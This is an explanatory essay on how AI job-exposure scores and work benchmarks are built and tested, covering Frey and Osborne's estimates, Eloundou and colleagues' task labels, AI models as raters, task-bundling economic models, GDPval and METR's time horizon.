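Coelli and Borland mostly criticise the hand-labelling. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O\*NET's list for them includes interviewing workers and advising managers on changes in operations. (Coelli and Borland also thought that AI couldn't interpret accounts, an objection that looks weaker now.) The assumption about data caused another problem, because many jobs involve collecting information. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations that the experts marked as automatable, 12 have average or above-average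 ratings for getting information. The classifier also gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that need more dexterity, even though dexterity was supposed to be a bottleneck that lowers them.

The cut-off of 0.7 is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, 64% of workers count as high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, 48% with 0.7 and 31% with 0.9.

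### Why 47% became 9%

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. They used the OECD's survey of adult skills, which asks individual workers what they do in their jobs, to estimate how the answers relate to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation. They then used that relation to predict each worker's probability, and concluded that 9% of US jobs were at risk.

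Scoring individual jobs instead of whole occupations can lower the count of people at high risk, even if nobody changes their mind about the technology. In an invented example, an occupation of 100 people has a probability of 0.75, so all 100 count as high risk. If each job is scored separately, the 40 people who do mostly routine work score 0.9, and the 60 who spend much of their time with clients score 0.65. The average is still 0.75, but only 40 people are above the cut-off.

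Arntz and colleagues interpreted their result this way, but Coelli and Borland doubt that this explains most of the fall. The survey data sort workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and cover a set list of tasks, so they blur differences between occupations. Suppose one group contains 50 people from an occupation that Frey and Osborne scored at 0.95 and 50 from one they scored at 0.15. If the survey answers don't differ between the two occupations, the best prediction for everyone is 0.55, and the number at high risk drops from 50 to zero even though nobody's job has become safer.

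If Coelli and Borland are right, the 9% is too low for much the same reason that the 47% is too high, because both figures depend on how many scores happen to fall on one side of a cutoff. The 9% is also not independent evidence about what computers can do, since it relies on the labels from the Oxford workshop.

### Counting tasks that a language model could speed up

Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, asked a narrower question in 2023. They took each O\*NET task and asked whether a worker with access to a language model could finish it in half the time or less without any loss of quality. People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both did the rating. The main labels are:

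- E0: no, the model would not halve the time.
- E1: yes, with the language model alone.
- E2: yes, but only with additional software built on the model.

A further label, E3, covers tasks that need the model to handle images, and later users generally treat it like E2.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure measures, explains how these labels become several scores. Alpha counts only tasks the model can do alone, gamma also counts tasks that need extra software, and beta, which the team preferred, gives those tasks half credit. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two labeled E1, five E2 and three E0, has an alpha of 20%, a beta of 45% and a gamma of 70%.

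*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the headline result that 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half. The rule measures time saved, so a four-hour task counts as exposed even if it still takes the worker two hours. Later users have not always kept to that meaning. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses the same scores but describes them as the share of tasks exposed to "LLM automation", which sounds much more like replacing workers than saving them time.

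Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks does not validly represent how people do most of the work in an occupation. Lund and colleagues traced how the scores spread into research that informs policy, often without this warning. Studies outside the United States also had to translate American occupations into their own categories, and a Danish study of chatbots could examine only the occupations that matched cleanly.

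The scores have stayed in use long after GPT-4 stopped being a leading model. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of working conditions, still uses the GPT-4 ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models. *Who Counts as Exposed?* attributes this partly to the original design, which made no provision for repeating the measurement. Researchers can also download scores for 900 occupations in a minute and compare their results with earlier papers. That comparability makes the scores a reasonable choice for replicating a 2024 result, but they don't describe well what AI can do now.

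### What happened to the jobs at high risk

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, compared employment growth in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. They used the OECD's risk scores, not Frey and Osborne's, so their study tests this kind of scoring but not Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate. Employment grew in every country. Within countries, it rose by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones.

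Used in 2012, the scores would have correctly predicted, on average, which jobs would grow more slowly, but "high risk" did not mean that the jobs would disappear. If a country had started with 1,000 jobs in each category, it would have ended with 1,060 high-risk jobs and 1,180 low-risk jobs, and the high-risk share would have fallen from 50% to about 47%.

Even a good ranking of jobs does not identify which workers will suffer. Workers with little education became more concentrated in high-risk occupations over the period, but their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups, largely because the number of such workers fell.

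Coelli and Borland ran a similar test with Frey and Osborne's own probabilities and US employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment in occupations above the 0.7 cut-off grew by about 7.4% over the five years. Growth was 6.6 percentage points slower at a probability of 1 than at a probability of 0, so this ranking was informative too. But economists already had a simpler classification from 2003, which sorted jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or cognitive. Once Coelli and Borland controlled for it, the gap shrank to 2.7 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the probabilities added no detectable information. Some of them were also far off. Frey and Osborne had put personal care aides at high risk, for example, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

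In fairness to Frey and Osborne, they wrote that they were estimating what technology could do, not forecasting how many jobs firms would actually automate. Their period of "perhaps a decade or two" also runs until 2033. But they wrote that the occupations with high probabilities would probably go "relatively soon", and most readers took away that message.

In their own 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne argued that generative AI had made creative work and online conversation easier to automate, while face-to-face work remained better protected. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) think that all three bottlenecks to automation have eased. One study they cite found that language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people.

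Broady and colleagues then looked at how employment changed between 2019 and 2024. They started with the 80 occupations that Tomlinson and colleagues had listed with the highest and lowest AI applicability, a score based on Copilot conversations, and matched 70 of them to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones (probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7), while low-risk occupations did better than either.

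The high-risk and moderate-risk groups are in the wrong order, but this may be due to one very small occupation. The high-risk average covers 36 occupations and appears to give each the same weight. Telemarketers fell by 51% and switchboard operators by 47%, while fashion and other models, the very small occupation, grew by 131%. Without it, the other 35 average about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk group. The 70 occupations also come from the two extremes of another score, so they cannot be used to test the 47% estimate for the whole economy.

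Employment in occupations with high AI applicability grew by 4% over the same period, while employment in those with low applicability fell by about 1%. This difference is not safe evidence that exposure to generative AI is harmless or even good for employment, because the pandemic affected the low-applicability occupations more. In 2020, employment fell by 9.5% in those occupations, many of which involve physical work, and by only 4.2% in the others. Only the last two years of data come after the release of ChatGPT, and in 2024 the high-applicability group shrank slightly.

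Studies that focus on language models disagree about timing. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) found that employment among young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work and grew where they mostly use it to assist with work. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* argues that the deterioration started too early for ChatGPT to be the cause.

Employment is also an imperfect test of a task score. Suppose AI comes to do half of the work accountants did in 2023, and accountants fill the time with other work. The number of accountants stays the same, so the score looks wrong even though it was right about every task on the list. To test the score directly, researchers would have to ask accountants which of the old tasks they still do and how long these take.

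### Scoring the same tasks again in 2026

One obvious way to fix old scores is to rate the tasks again. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, did this for every task in O\*NET. They updated the rating rule to refer to a 2026 AI agent that can use a browser and ordinary office software. They had AI models do the rating and gave them news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do, along with O\*NET's description of the workplace.

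The documents made the labels much more stable. When a setting that makes a model's answers more random was turned up, more than 20% of the tasks changed label without the documents, compared with fewer than 1.6% with them. A stable label can still be wrong, so five people compared the two kinds of label in 200 cases where they differed. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70% of cases and the other in 24%. All five belonged to the research group, but they did not see which label was which.

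Some tasks that GPT-4 had labeled in 2023 as needing extra software were now labeled as directly exposed, because an agent can operate the software itself. But more tasks than before were labeled as having no exposure. Mouchel and colleagues attribute this increase to the evidence and the workplace descriptions, which made the raters less likely to assume that AI would save time on work that involves physical activity or meeting people.

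The same three researchers examined the shifts more closely in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, with seven AI models as raters. These models put 12–24% of tasks in the classes that depend on additional software or vision, compared with 41% for GPT-4. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with an exposure above 0.5, and shows how much that number depends on the credit these tasks receive.

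| Credit for tasks that need extra software or vision | GPT-4 labels, 2023 | New labels, seven models weighted equally | New labels, models weighted to fit Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With no credit for software that nobody has built, rescoring more than doubles the number of exposed workers if the models have equal weights. With full credit, it cuts the number by a third. The researchers argue that no data can settle how much credit is right. But the purpose of the evaluation can narrow the choice. An evaluation of what workers could do this month with the tools they already have should give little or no credit for unbuilt software, while one used to plan training for the next ten years should give a good deal.

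Scores for individual occupations changed a lot. On the version weighted to fit Claude use, with half credit, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. Scores fell by at least 0.05 for 65% of occupations and rose by at least that much for 7%.

The same version also shifts exposure towards better-paid work. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 drops from 4.7% to 0.5%, while among the highest-paid fifth it rises from 34% to 38%. A government that gave retraining money to occupations above 0.5 would help rather different people if it used this version. Part of the shift comes from fitting the scores to Claude's users, who are not typical workers, as Yin and Ogut showed. The fit also gives half the total weight to one model,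 the most cautious of the seven.

The new labels also have gaps. Of the tasks that people are known to use Claude for, the version fitted to Claude use marks 24% as unexposed. Some of these labels are correct, since someone can use AI for part of a task without halving the time it takes. But a reader who takes "unexposed" to mean "people don't use AI for this" will often be wrong.

### When AI models do the rating

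GPT-4 helped rate the tasks in 2023, and most of the 2026 studies also use AI models as raters. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested whether the choice of model matters by using three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, to apply Eloundou and colleagues' rule to the same tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%.

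Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the share of the average job's tasks rated as exposed ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on which AI model did the scoring. The share of occupations rated at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. The models' ratings also differed on which jobs were most exposed. For example, Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

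The disagreement also affects research on employment. When Yin and colleagues related exposure to employment in US counties, the estimate ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive and insignificant, depending on which model rated exposure. A researcher who used only one model could not have noticed this.

Other studies found more agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a different rule and rates tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for success). The occupation scores from its three raters correlated at about 0.97, and each rater's average was between 29 and 33 out of 100. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), two models gave the same label on a four-level scale for only 48% of tasks, but they agreed on whether a task was exposed at all for 75% of them.

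These results are compatible, partly because correlations ignore differences in level. If one rater scores every occupation exactly 20 points higher than another does, their scores correlate perfectly, but the first rater will put many more occupations above a cut-off of 50. Agreement also depends on the scoring rule. The question "Could a worker do this in half the time?" leaves the rater to imagine the worker, the software and the standard of the result, and different models probably imagine them differently. A rule with more concrete steps leaves less to imagine. Even high agreement does not prove accuracy, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

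It is also unclear which scores deserve the most suspicion. Lund and colleagues report that the models' scores in Yin's study differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found the most disagreement on administrative and clerical tasks, even though those might seem easy to score.

Unreliable raters complicate the simple test for an outdated evaluation, which is to score the old list again with a current system. In the public sector study, older versions of the models scored tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors did. The newer models' higher scores may reflect real progress in AI, or just more lenient scoring. Yin and colleagues regard the approach as circular because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. They warn that running an old rule with a new model biases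 the scores relative to the originals.

An evaluator can roughly separate the two explanations by keeping the rater fixed and changing the AI system that the rule describes. If one model rates every task twice, once for a 2023 chatbot and once for a 2026 agent, its general tendency to give high scores affects both sets, so much of that effect should cancel out in the difference. Having people rate a sample of the tasks also helps.

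A more direct approach is to have an AI system attempt the work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares scores from simulated tasks with scores from a written rule, or rubric. For the tasks with the highest exposure, O\*NET's ratings of the basic skills an occupation needs explain 53% of the variation in the rubric scores but only 8.5% of the variation in the simulation scores. Of those skills, programming has the strongest influence on the rubric scores. A rater using the rubric may be judging partly by the kind of job, while the simulation may pick up something more specific to the task. The simulation scores could also just be noisier.

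Michael Webb's measure compares the text of task descriptions with that of AI patents, so it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of the tasks. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* reports a correlation of −0.03 between Webb's scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues. Two measures of the same thing should be correlated, so at least one of them must be measuring something else.

Combining several scores can help. Lund and colleagues describe work by Morgan Frank and others, who found that individual exposure scores correlate only weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of established scores explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a British study, collects probabilities from nine AI raters instead of single labels, so that the final estimates can reflect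 the raters' uncertainty and disagreement. Averaging reduces the effect of individual raters' quirks, but it doesn't correct errors they all share, such as those caused by a task list that leaves out half of the job.

### Checking an exposure figure

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* warns readers that nobody can yet know whether current exposure estimates are correct. They can still find out what a figure measures, and five details matter most:

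- Date. An exposure figure has at least three dates: when somebody recorded the tasks, which AI system the raters had in mind, and which year the employment data come from. Frey and Osborne combined O\*NET and employment data from 2010 with expert opinion from 2013. A publication date of 2026 says nothing about any of the three.
- Unit. The percentage may refer to tasks, jobs, occupations or workers, and even experts mix these up. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin gives 14–51% as the share of occupations with high exposure, whereas the university's account gives it as the share of an average job's tasks.
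- Rule. A task may count because AI could do all of it, because AI could halve the time, or because people already use AI for it. The rule also includes any cut-off and any credit for software that does not exist yet. If moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the conclusion, the conclusion is weak.
- Rater. Experts, workers and AI models can all give different answers. A figure from a single AI model needs a second model beside it, and Yin recommends publishing the whole range.
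- Weights. Tasks may count equally, by importance or by time, and occupations may count equally or by the number of people in them. Equal weights let a few thousand fashion models offset the losses of much larger occupations.

These details explain many apparent contradictions. Eloundou and colleagues report that 19% of US workers have at least half of their tasks exposed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* uses their published GPT-4 scores and puts the share at 28%. The choice between human and GPT-4 ratings and the year of the employment data could account for the gap, so neither figure has to be wrong. But someone who saw 19% in a 2023 report and 28% in a 2026 report could easily conclude that AI had spread to another 9% of the workforce, when both figures describe what raters thought a language model could do in 2023.

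## Going from task scores to predictions about jobs

Even a perfectly accurate exposure score does not show whether employers will want more or fewer people in a job. Most scores are averages over an occupation's tasks, and two jobs with the same average can have quite different outcomes.

### Two jobs with the same average

Two hypothetical jobs each have five tasks that take eight hours a week. AI helps a claims clerk a little with everything, so each task is 20% exposed. A building surveyor's report writing is 100% exposed, but AI doesn't help with the site visits, measurements, client meetings or negotiations with builders. Both jobs have an average exposure of 20%.

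Suppose human work on a task loses value in proportion to the task's exposure. The clerk's work is then worth 20% less, and moving time between tasks doesn't help because all five have lost the same amount. The surveyor would lose 20% by continuing to write reports, but could instead spend ten hours on each of the other four tasks. If output grows with the square root of the hours, each of these tasks yields about 12% more. The surveyor's total falls from 5 to 4 × 1.118 = 4.47, a loss of 11%. If the remaining tasks also become 12% more valuable, perhaps because cheaper reports attract more clients, the loss disappears.

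Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, turned this idea into a model with two measures of exposure. If ε is the improvement that AI brings to a task and ω is the task's weight in the job, they are

average: m = Σ ωε

concentration: C = Σ ω(ε − m)².

Concentration is the weighted variance of exposure across tasks. With exposure scores in place of ε, it is 0 for the clerk and (1/5 × 0.8²) + (4/5 × 0.2²) = 0.16 for the surveyor. For an occupation at a particular firm, the model gives approximately

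change in employment = −a·m + b·C + effect of the firm's growth + effect of the wider economy.

The coefficient b is positive because people move their time to the tasks that AI has affected least. The sign of the first term depends on an assumption, because average exposure lowers employment only if AI replaces people within a task more easily than the firm can shift work towards an occupation that has become more productive.

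### What happened in firms that adopted AI

Hampole and colleagues tested the model on publicly traded US firms from 2014 to 2023, using 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job postings. They measured exposure in three steps:

1. They found the employees who build AI applications for their firms, and used a language model to extract over a million uses of AI from their job descriptions. One employee at JP Morgan, for example, worked on forecasting fraud in lending.
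2. They compared the text of each use with every O\*NET task and counted the most similar 5% of pairs as related.
3. They defined a task's exposure at a firm as the share of the firm's AI uses related to it, then calculated the average and concentration for each occupation and scaled both by how much AI the firm used.

An accountant at Walmart can therefore have a different score from an accountant at JP Morgan, which is impossible with a score that varies only by occupation. The researchers also checked whether exposure meant replacement. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the firm's demand for related skills in its job postings fell by about 2% over five years.

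Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so simply comparing adopters with other firms could mislead. The researchers needed an instrument, something that affects a firm's growth only through AI adoption. They used the universities each firm recruited from in 2005–2009, and the share of those universities' graduates who later did AI work at other firms. State Street recruited mainly in New England, and its competitor BNY Mellon mainly in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If New England's universities later produced more AI specialists, State Street could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons unrelated to its prospects. The instrument fails if the old recruiting ties brought other advantages. The results weakened only slightly when the researchers excluded the 50 universities and 50 firms with the most AI workers, along with high-tech industries.

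The table shows how an occupation's employment at a firm changed over five years when each measure was one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Simple regression | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | −5.7% to −8.7% | −10.4% to −15.6% |
| Concentration | +1.3% to +1.9% | +7.5% to +9.1% |
| Firm's use of AI | +10% to +11% | almost +20% |

The average and the concentration tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.67. In the researchers' preferred estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in the average has an effect of −14.5%, and the same increase in concentration has an effect of +7.5%. A job whose average is one standard deviation higher would therefore typically change by about −14.5% + 0.67 × 7.5% = −9.5%, so concentration offsets roughly a third of the loss even before the firm grows.

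The concentration estimate is the less secure of the two because it is about five times larger with the instrument than without it. Hampole and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy measurement. The first version of their paper used a different instrument, based on which firms hire from one another, and got almost the same results (−14% and +8%), which is some reassurance.

The combined effects were small for most jobs. Well-paid occupations had the highest average exposure, but it was concentrated in a few tasks and their employers were growing fast, so their share of employment rose slightly. Food preparation jobs had little exposure, yet AI lowered their employment by an estimated 4.6% relative to other jobs because their employers rarely adopted it and grew more slowly. Someone with only an exposure score would have called those jobs safe. AI explains about 14–16% of the variation in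 employment growth between occupations.

These estimates mostly concern AI from before ChatGPT, and they compare occupations with one another, so they cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. They also apply a single O\*NET task list, from May 2024, to the whole decade. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) avoided a fixed list in *Technology and Labor Markets*. They had a language model write new task descriptions for each decade from 1850 to 2010, then compared the descriptions with patents. They found the same pattern in every period except 1880–1920, when occupation definitions changed. However, no one can check the earliest descriptions by interviewing workers from the time.

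### Tasks that depend on each other

The surveyor's reports are only as good as their measurements. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which overall quality is found by multiplying together the quality of each task. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose the surveyor's quality on a task is the number of hours spent on it divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. With eight hours on each of five tasks, the quality of the whole job is 0.8⁵ = 0.33. If AI takes over the reports at a quality of 0.8, the surveyor has ten hours for each of the other four tasks, and the quality of the whole job rises to 1⁴ × 0.8 = 0.8. That is more than twice as good, even though the AI writes reports no better than the surveyor did. An AI that wrote reports at a quality of only 0.5 would still raise the quality of the whole job from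 0.33 to 0.5.

A task-by-task comparison of AI with people would miss this gain. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices which add up task scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements, and that partial automation can raise workers' income because it makes the remaining bottlenecks more valuable. The result assumes that task qualities multiply and that the worker puts the freed time into the remaining tasks. If the employer instead cuts the surveyor's week to 32 hours, quality is 0.33 again.

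The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of necessary steps, in which AI can carry out neighbouring steps as a chain. If three of six steps suit AI and are adjacent, a person may need to hand over and check the work only once. If they alternate with human steps, there are three handovers. A firm may even give AI a step that people do better, to avoid breaking a chain. Demirer and colleagues found that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so an evaluator has to get it from the people who do the work.

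Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" because a shortage of one limits the value of all the others. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and at that value, perfect automation of cognitive work worth a third of the economy raises output by less than 20%. This small gain depends on the low value of σ. With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50%, at 0.75 output more than triples, and at 1 it becomes infinite.

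### When AI does the remaining tasks too

All these offsets depend on people still having tasks to do. Suppose AI fully takes over the surveyor's tasks one at a time. Average exposure is 0.2 after the first task, then 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, while concentration is 0.16, then 0.24, 0.24, 0.16 and 0. The offset is largest about halfway through and disappears at the end, when the surveyor has no other task to move to.

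In the O-ring example, the change can come suddenly. If AI can do all five tasks at a quality of 0.8, the firm gets 0.33 without the surveyor and 0.8 with the surveyor doing four of them, so the surveyor adds 0.47. If the AI's quality rises to 0.99, the firm gets 0.95 without the surveyor and 0.99 with the surveyor. The surveyor then adds only 0.04, which may not be worth a salary. An evaluator who had seen employment hold steady as the AI improved could easily have predicted that it would continue to do so.

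In Jones and Tonetti's model, long-run growth and the division of income depend on whether people keep the last few tasks. If people keep 5% of tasks forever and machines do the rest infinitely well, output rises about 3.6-fold with their value of σ. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, and almost all income goes to labour. If machines take over every task, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. When the model follows the historical pattern of US business, the two outcomes look almost the same for the next 75 years. When machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth under full automation explodes around 2060. Today's employment figures are therefore a poor guide to whether people will keep those last tasks.

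Jones and Tonetti's model also has a fixed set of tasks. They treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so a tractor is a new way to till the soil. They chose this for simplicity, and the model leaves out jobs made of tasks that nobody did before. New tasks would protect employment only for as long as people did them better or more cheaply than AI.

### Which tasks disappear, and who gains

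Neither the average nor the concentration shows whether AI automated the difficult or the easy part of a job. In a model by David Autor and Neil Thompson, which Schmidt and colleagues summarise, automating the tasks that need little expertise can reduce employment in a job and raise its pay, because everyone who stays has to be able to do the difficult part. This could happen to surveyors if AI took over routine reports. By the same logic, if AI instead diagnosed structural defects, a skill that takes years to learn, more people could do the remaining work, so pay would fall and employment might rise. The average is 0.2 and the concentration 0.16 in both cases. An evaluator should therefore mark the tasks that take longest to learn, and look at pay as well as employment when testing a forecast.

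Firms can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that if the price of expertise stays the same, changes in a job's pay depend on its most expert task. Firms may keep a senior job and eliminate the junior job that included the automated task, so a score for the senior job alone would not reflect the loss of the junior one.

People in the same job can also fare differently. Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann argue in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2025) that workers gain when automation shifts a job towards what they do best and lose when it takes over their speciality. A surveyor who is good with clients but slow at writing would welcome the AI, while a colleague known for excellent reports would not. Age may matter too. In Schmidt and colleagues' long-run data, the benefit of concentrated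 exposure was especially large for the youngest workers already in an occupation.

### Producing work and judging it

Many people expect AI to produce drafts and humans to judge them. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) tested whether the distinction between producing work and judging it helps to predict employment. A language model rated all 19,265 task statements in a 2021 version of O\*NET from 0 (purely judging) to 100 (purely producing). Four people independently rated 200 of the statements. The model's ratings correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four, although two people's ratings of the same statement differed by 24 points on average.

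Gan's theory assumes that some judging always stays with people, because somebody has to certify the result and take responsibility for it. Cheaper production then reduces the need for labour most in jobs that consist mainly of producing. It also creates more work to judge. Suppose software checks 20% of drafts and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% are checked. If the number of drafts doubles but the number of checkers stays the same, only 40% are checked.

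White-collar occupations with more producing work did grow more slowly. A job with ten percentage points more of it grew by roughly one percentage point less per year. But this was already true in 2012–2016, and Gan found no break after 2022, though the test could have detected only a large one. Several other results also count against a simple story about AI:

- The pattern mostly reflects differences between broad groups, such as office support and management. Within these groups, the estimate for 2019–2025 shrank from −0.70 to −0.14 and was no longer statistically significant.
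- Comparing the same occupation across industries gave only weak and inconsistent evidence that producing jobs shrank more where firms had already adopted AI.
- Employment of workers aged 22–30 did not fall relative to that of older workers in these occupations. The data cover only people in the labour force and don't record hiring, so they could miss firms that stopped recruiting juniors.
- O\*NET's existing ratings of evaluation activities predicted employment growth better than the new score did.

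These null results don't rule out the theory, but it is too early to forecast a job's future from its share of judging work. They also leave the long-run effects open. If juniors learn to judge work by producing it, handing that production to AI could lead to a shortage of experienced judges, which would appear only when today's juniors should have become senior.

Gan also looked at ICLR, a machine-learning conference where submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews per paper has stayed at about four since 2021, partly because the conference began requiring an author of every submission to sign up as a reviewer. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026. A count of reviews per paper would not have shown the shorter reviews or the extra work for authors.

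### Radiologists, ten years after the forecast

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that by November 2026 the American College of Radiology listed more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator and called the shortage of radiologists a "crisis". Some hospitals and imaging centres had had backlogs of more than a month. The forecast left out much of the job, because reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks.

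People disagree about how much this case proves. The shortage comes partly from an ageing population that needs more scans, and demand for radiologists might have grown even faster without AI. A shortage can also arise because too few people train, so it doesn't necessarily mean employment has grown. It is also easy to pick an example of a job that survived. Automatic switching took over nearly everything telephone operators did, and Schmidt and colleagues use operators as their example of a sharp fall in demand for labour.

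The AI products on the college's list now help to draft reports as well as find tumours. To judge whether radiologists will keep avoiding the operators' fate, an evaluator would need to know how radiologists now divide their hours between reading scans and other work, and how much of that other work AI is starting to do.

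## Building benchmarks that represent work, and telling when they no longer do

Exposure scores rely on guesses about whether an AI system could do a task, while a benchmark has the system attempt it. But somebody still has to choose the tasks, and the people whose work they represent may soon change how they work. GDPval and METR's time horizon, both from 2025, are careful attempts to connect test results with human work. GDPval compares an AI system's finished work with a professional's, while the time horizon expresses a system's ability as a length of human working time.

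### GDPval

An OpenAI team built GDPval from the top down, starting with the whole economy and ending with single assignments. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe the steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product.
2. In each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the tasks were digital. The tasks came from O\*NET, with weights for relevance, importance and frequency, and a language model decided which were digital. This gave 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year.
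3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 requests for each occupation, based on their own work. They attached the necessary files and supplied a finished piece of work for comparison. A request takes a professional seven hours on average.
4. Other experts reviewed each of the 1,320 requests, about five times on average.
5. Graders from the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI and some by people, and ranked them.

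GDPval's main score is the share of comparisons in which graders rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven systems in the paper, with 47.6% on a subset of 220 requests. AI companies have released much stronger systems since then, so this 2025 figure is a poor guide to how current systems would score.

It also didn't mean that AI could do 47.6% of these jobs. GDPval leaves out physical work, proprietary software, and anything that requires talking to other people or knowing a workplace well. Each request contains all the context, whereas in an office somebody has to find out what the client wants and write it down. So the experts who wrote the requests had done part of the job before the test began, which makes AI look more useful than it would be on a vague request. The models did worse when the researchers removed some of the context.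 The test could also understate AI's usefulness, because the AI can't ask questions or correct its work after feedback.

GDPval scores also depend on the instructions and software a model is given. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files carefully and changing some of the software around it raised its score by about five percentage points. Anyone comparing GDPval results from different years needs to know whether the instructions or software changed too.

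### METR's time horizon

METR instead measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes without AI, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

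METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task gets twice as long. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is h = 2^(α/β). The same curve can then be written as

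log(p/(1 − p)) = β log₂(h/t).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, and its log-odds of success rise by β = 0.6 each time task length halves. A 30-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the log-odds are 1.2 and the model succeeds 77% of the time. On an eight-hour task it succeeds 23% of the time. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of 1.39, so tasks must be 2.3 halvings below the horizon, or about 24 minutes long. Kwa and colleagues likewise found 80% horizons to be roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

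Readers often misunderstand this number. It does not measure how long an AI system works, since systems usually finish much faster than people do. It is also not the length of the longest task a model can complete, since the model in the example still completes almost a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* briefly describes it as the longest task before giving the correct method.

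A 50% chance of success also hides a good deal of variation between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

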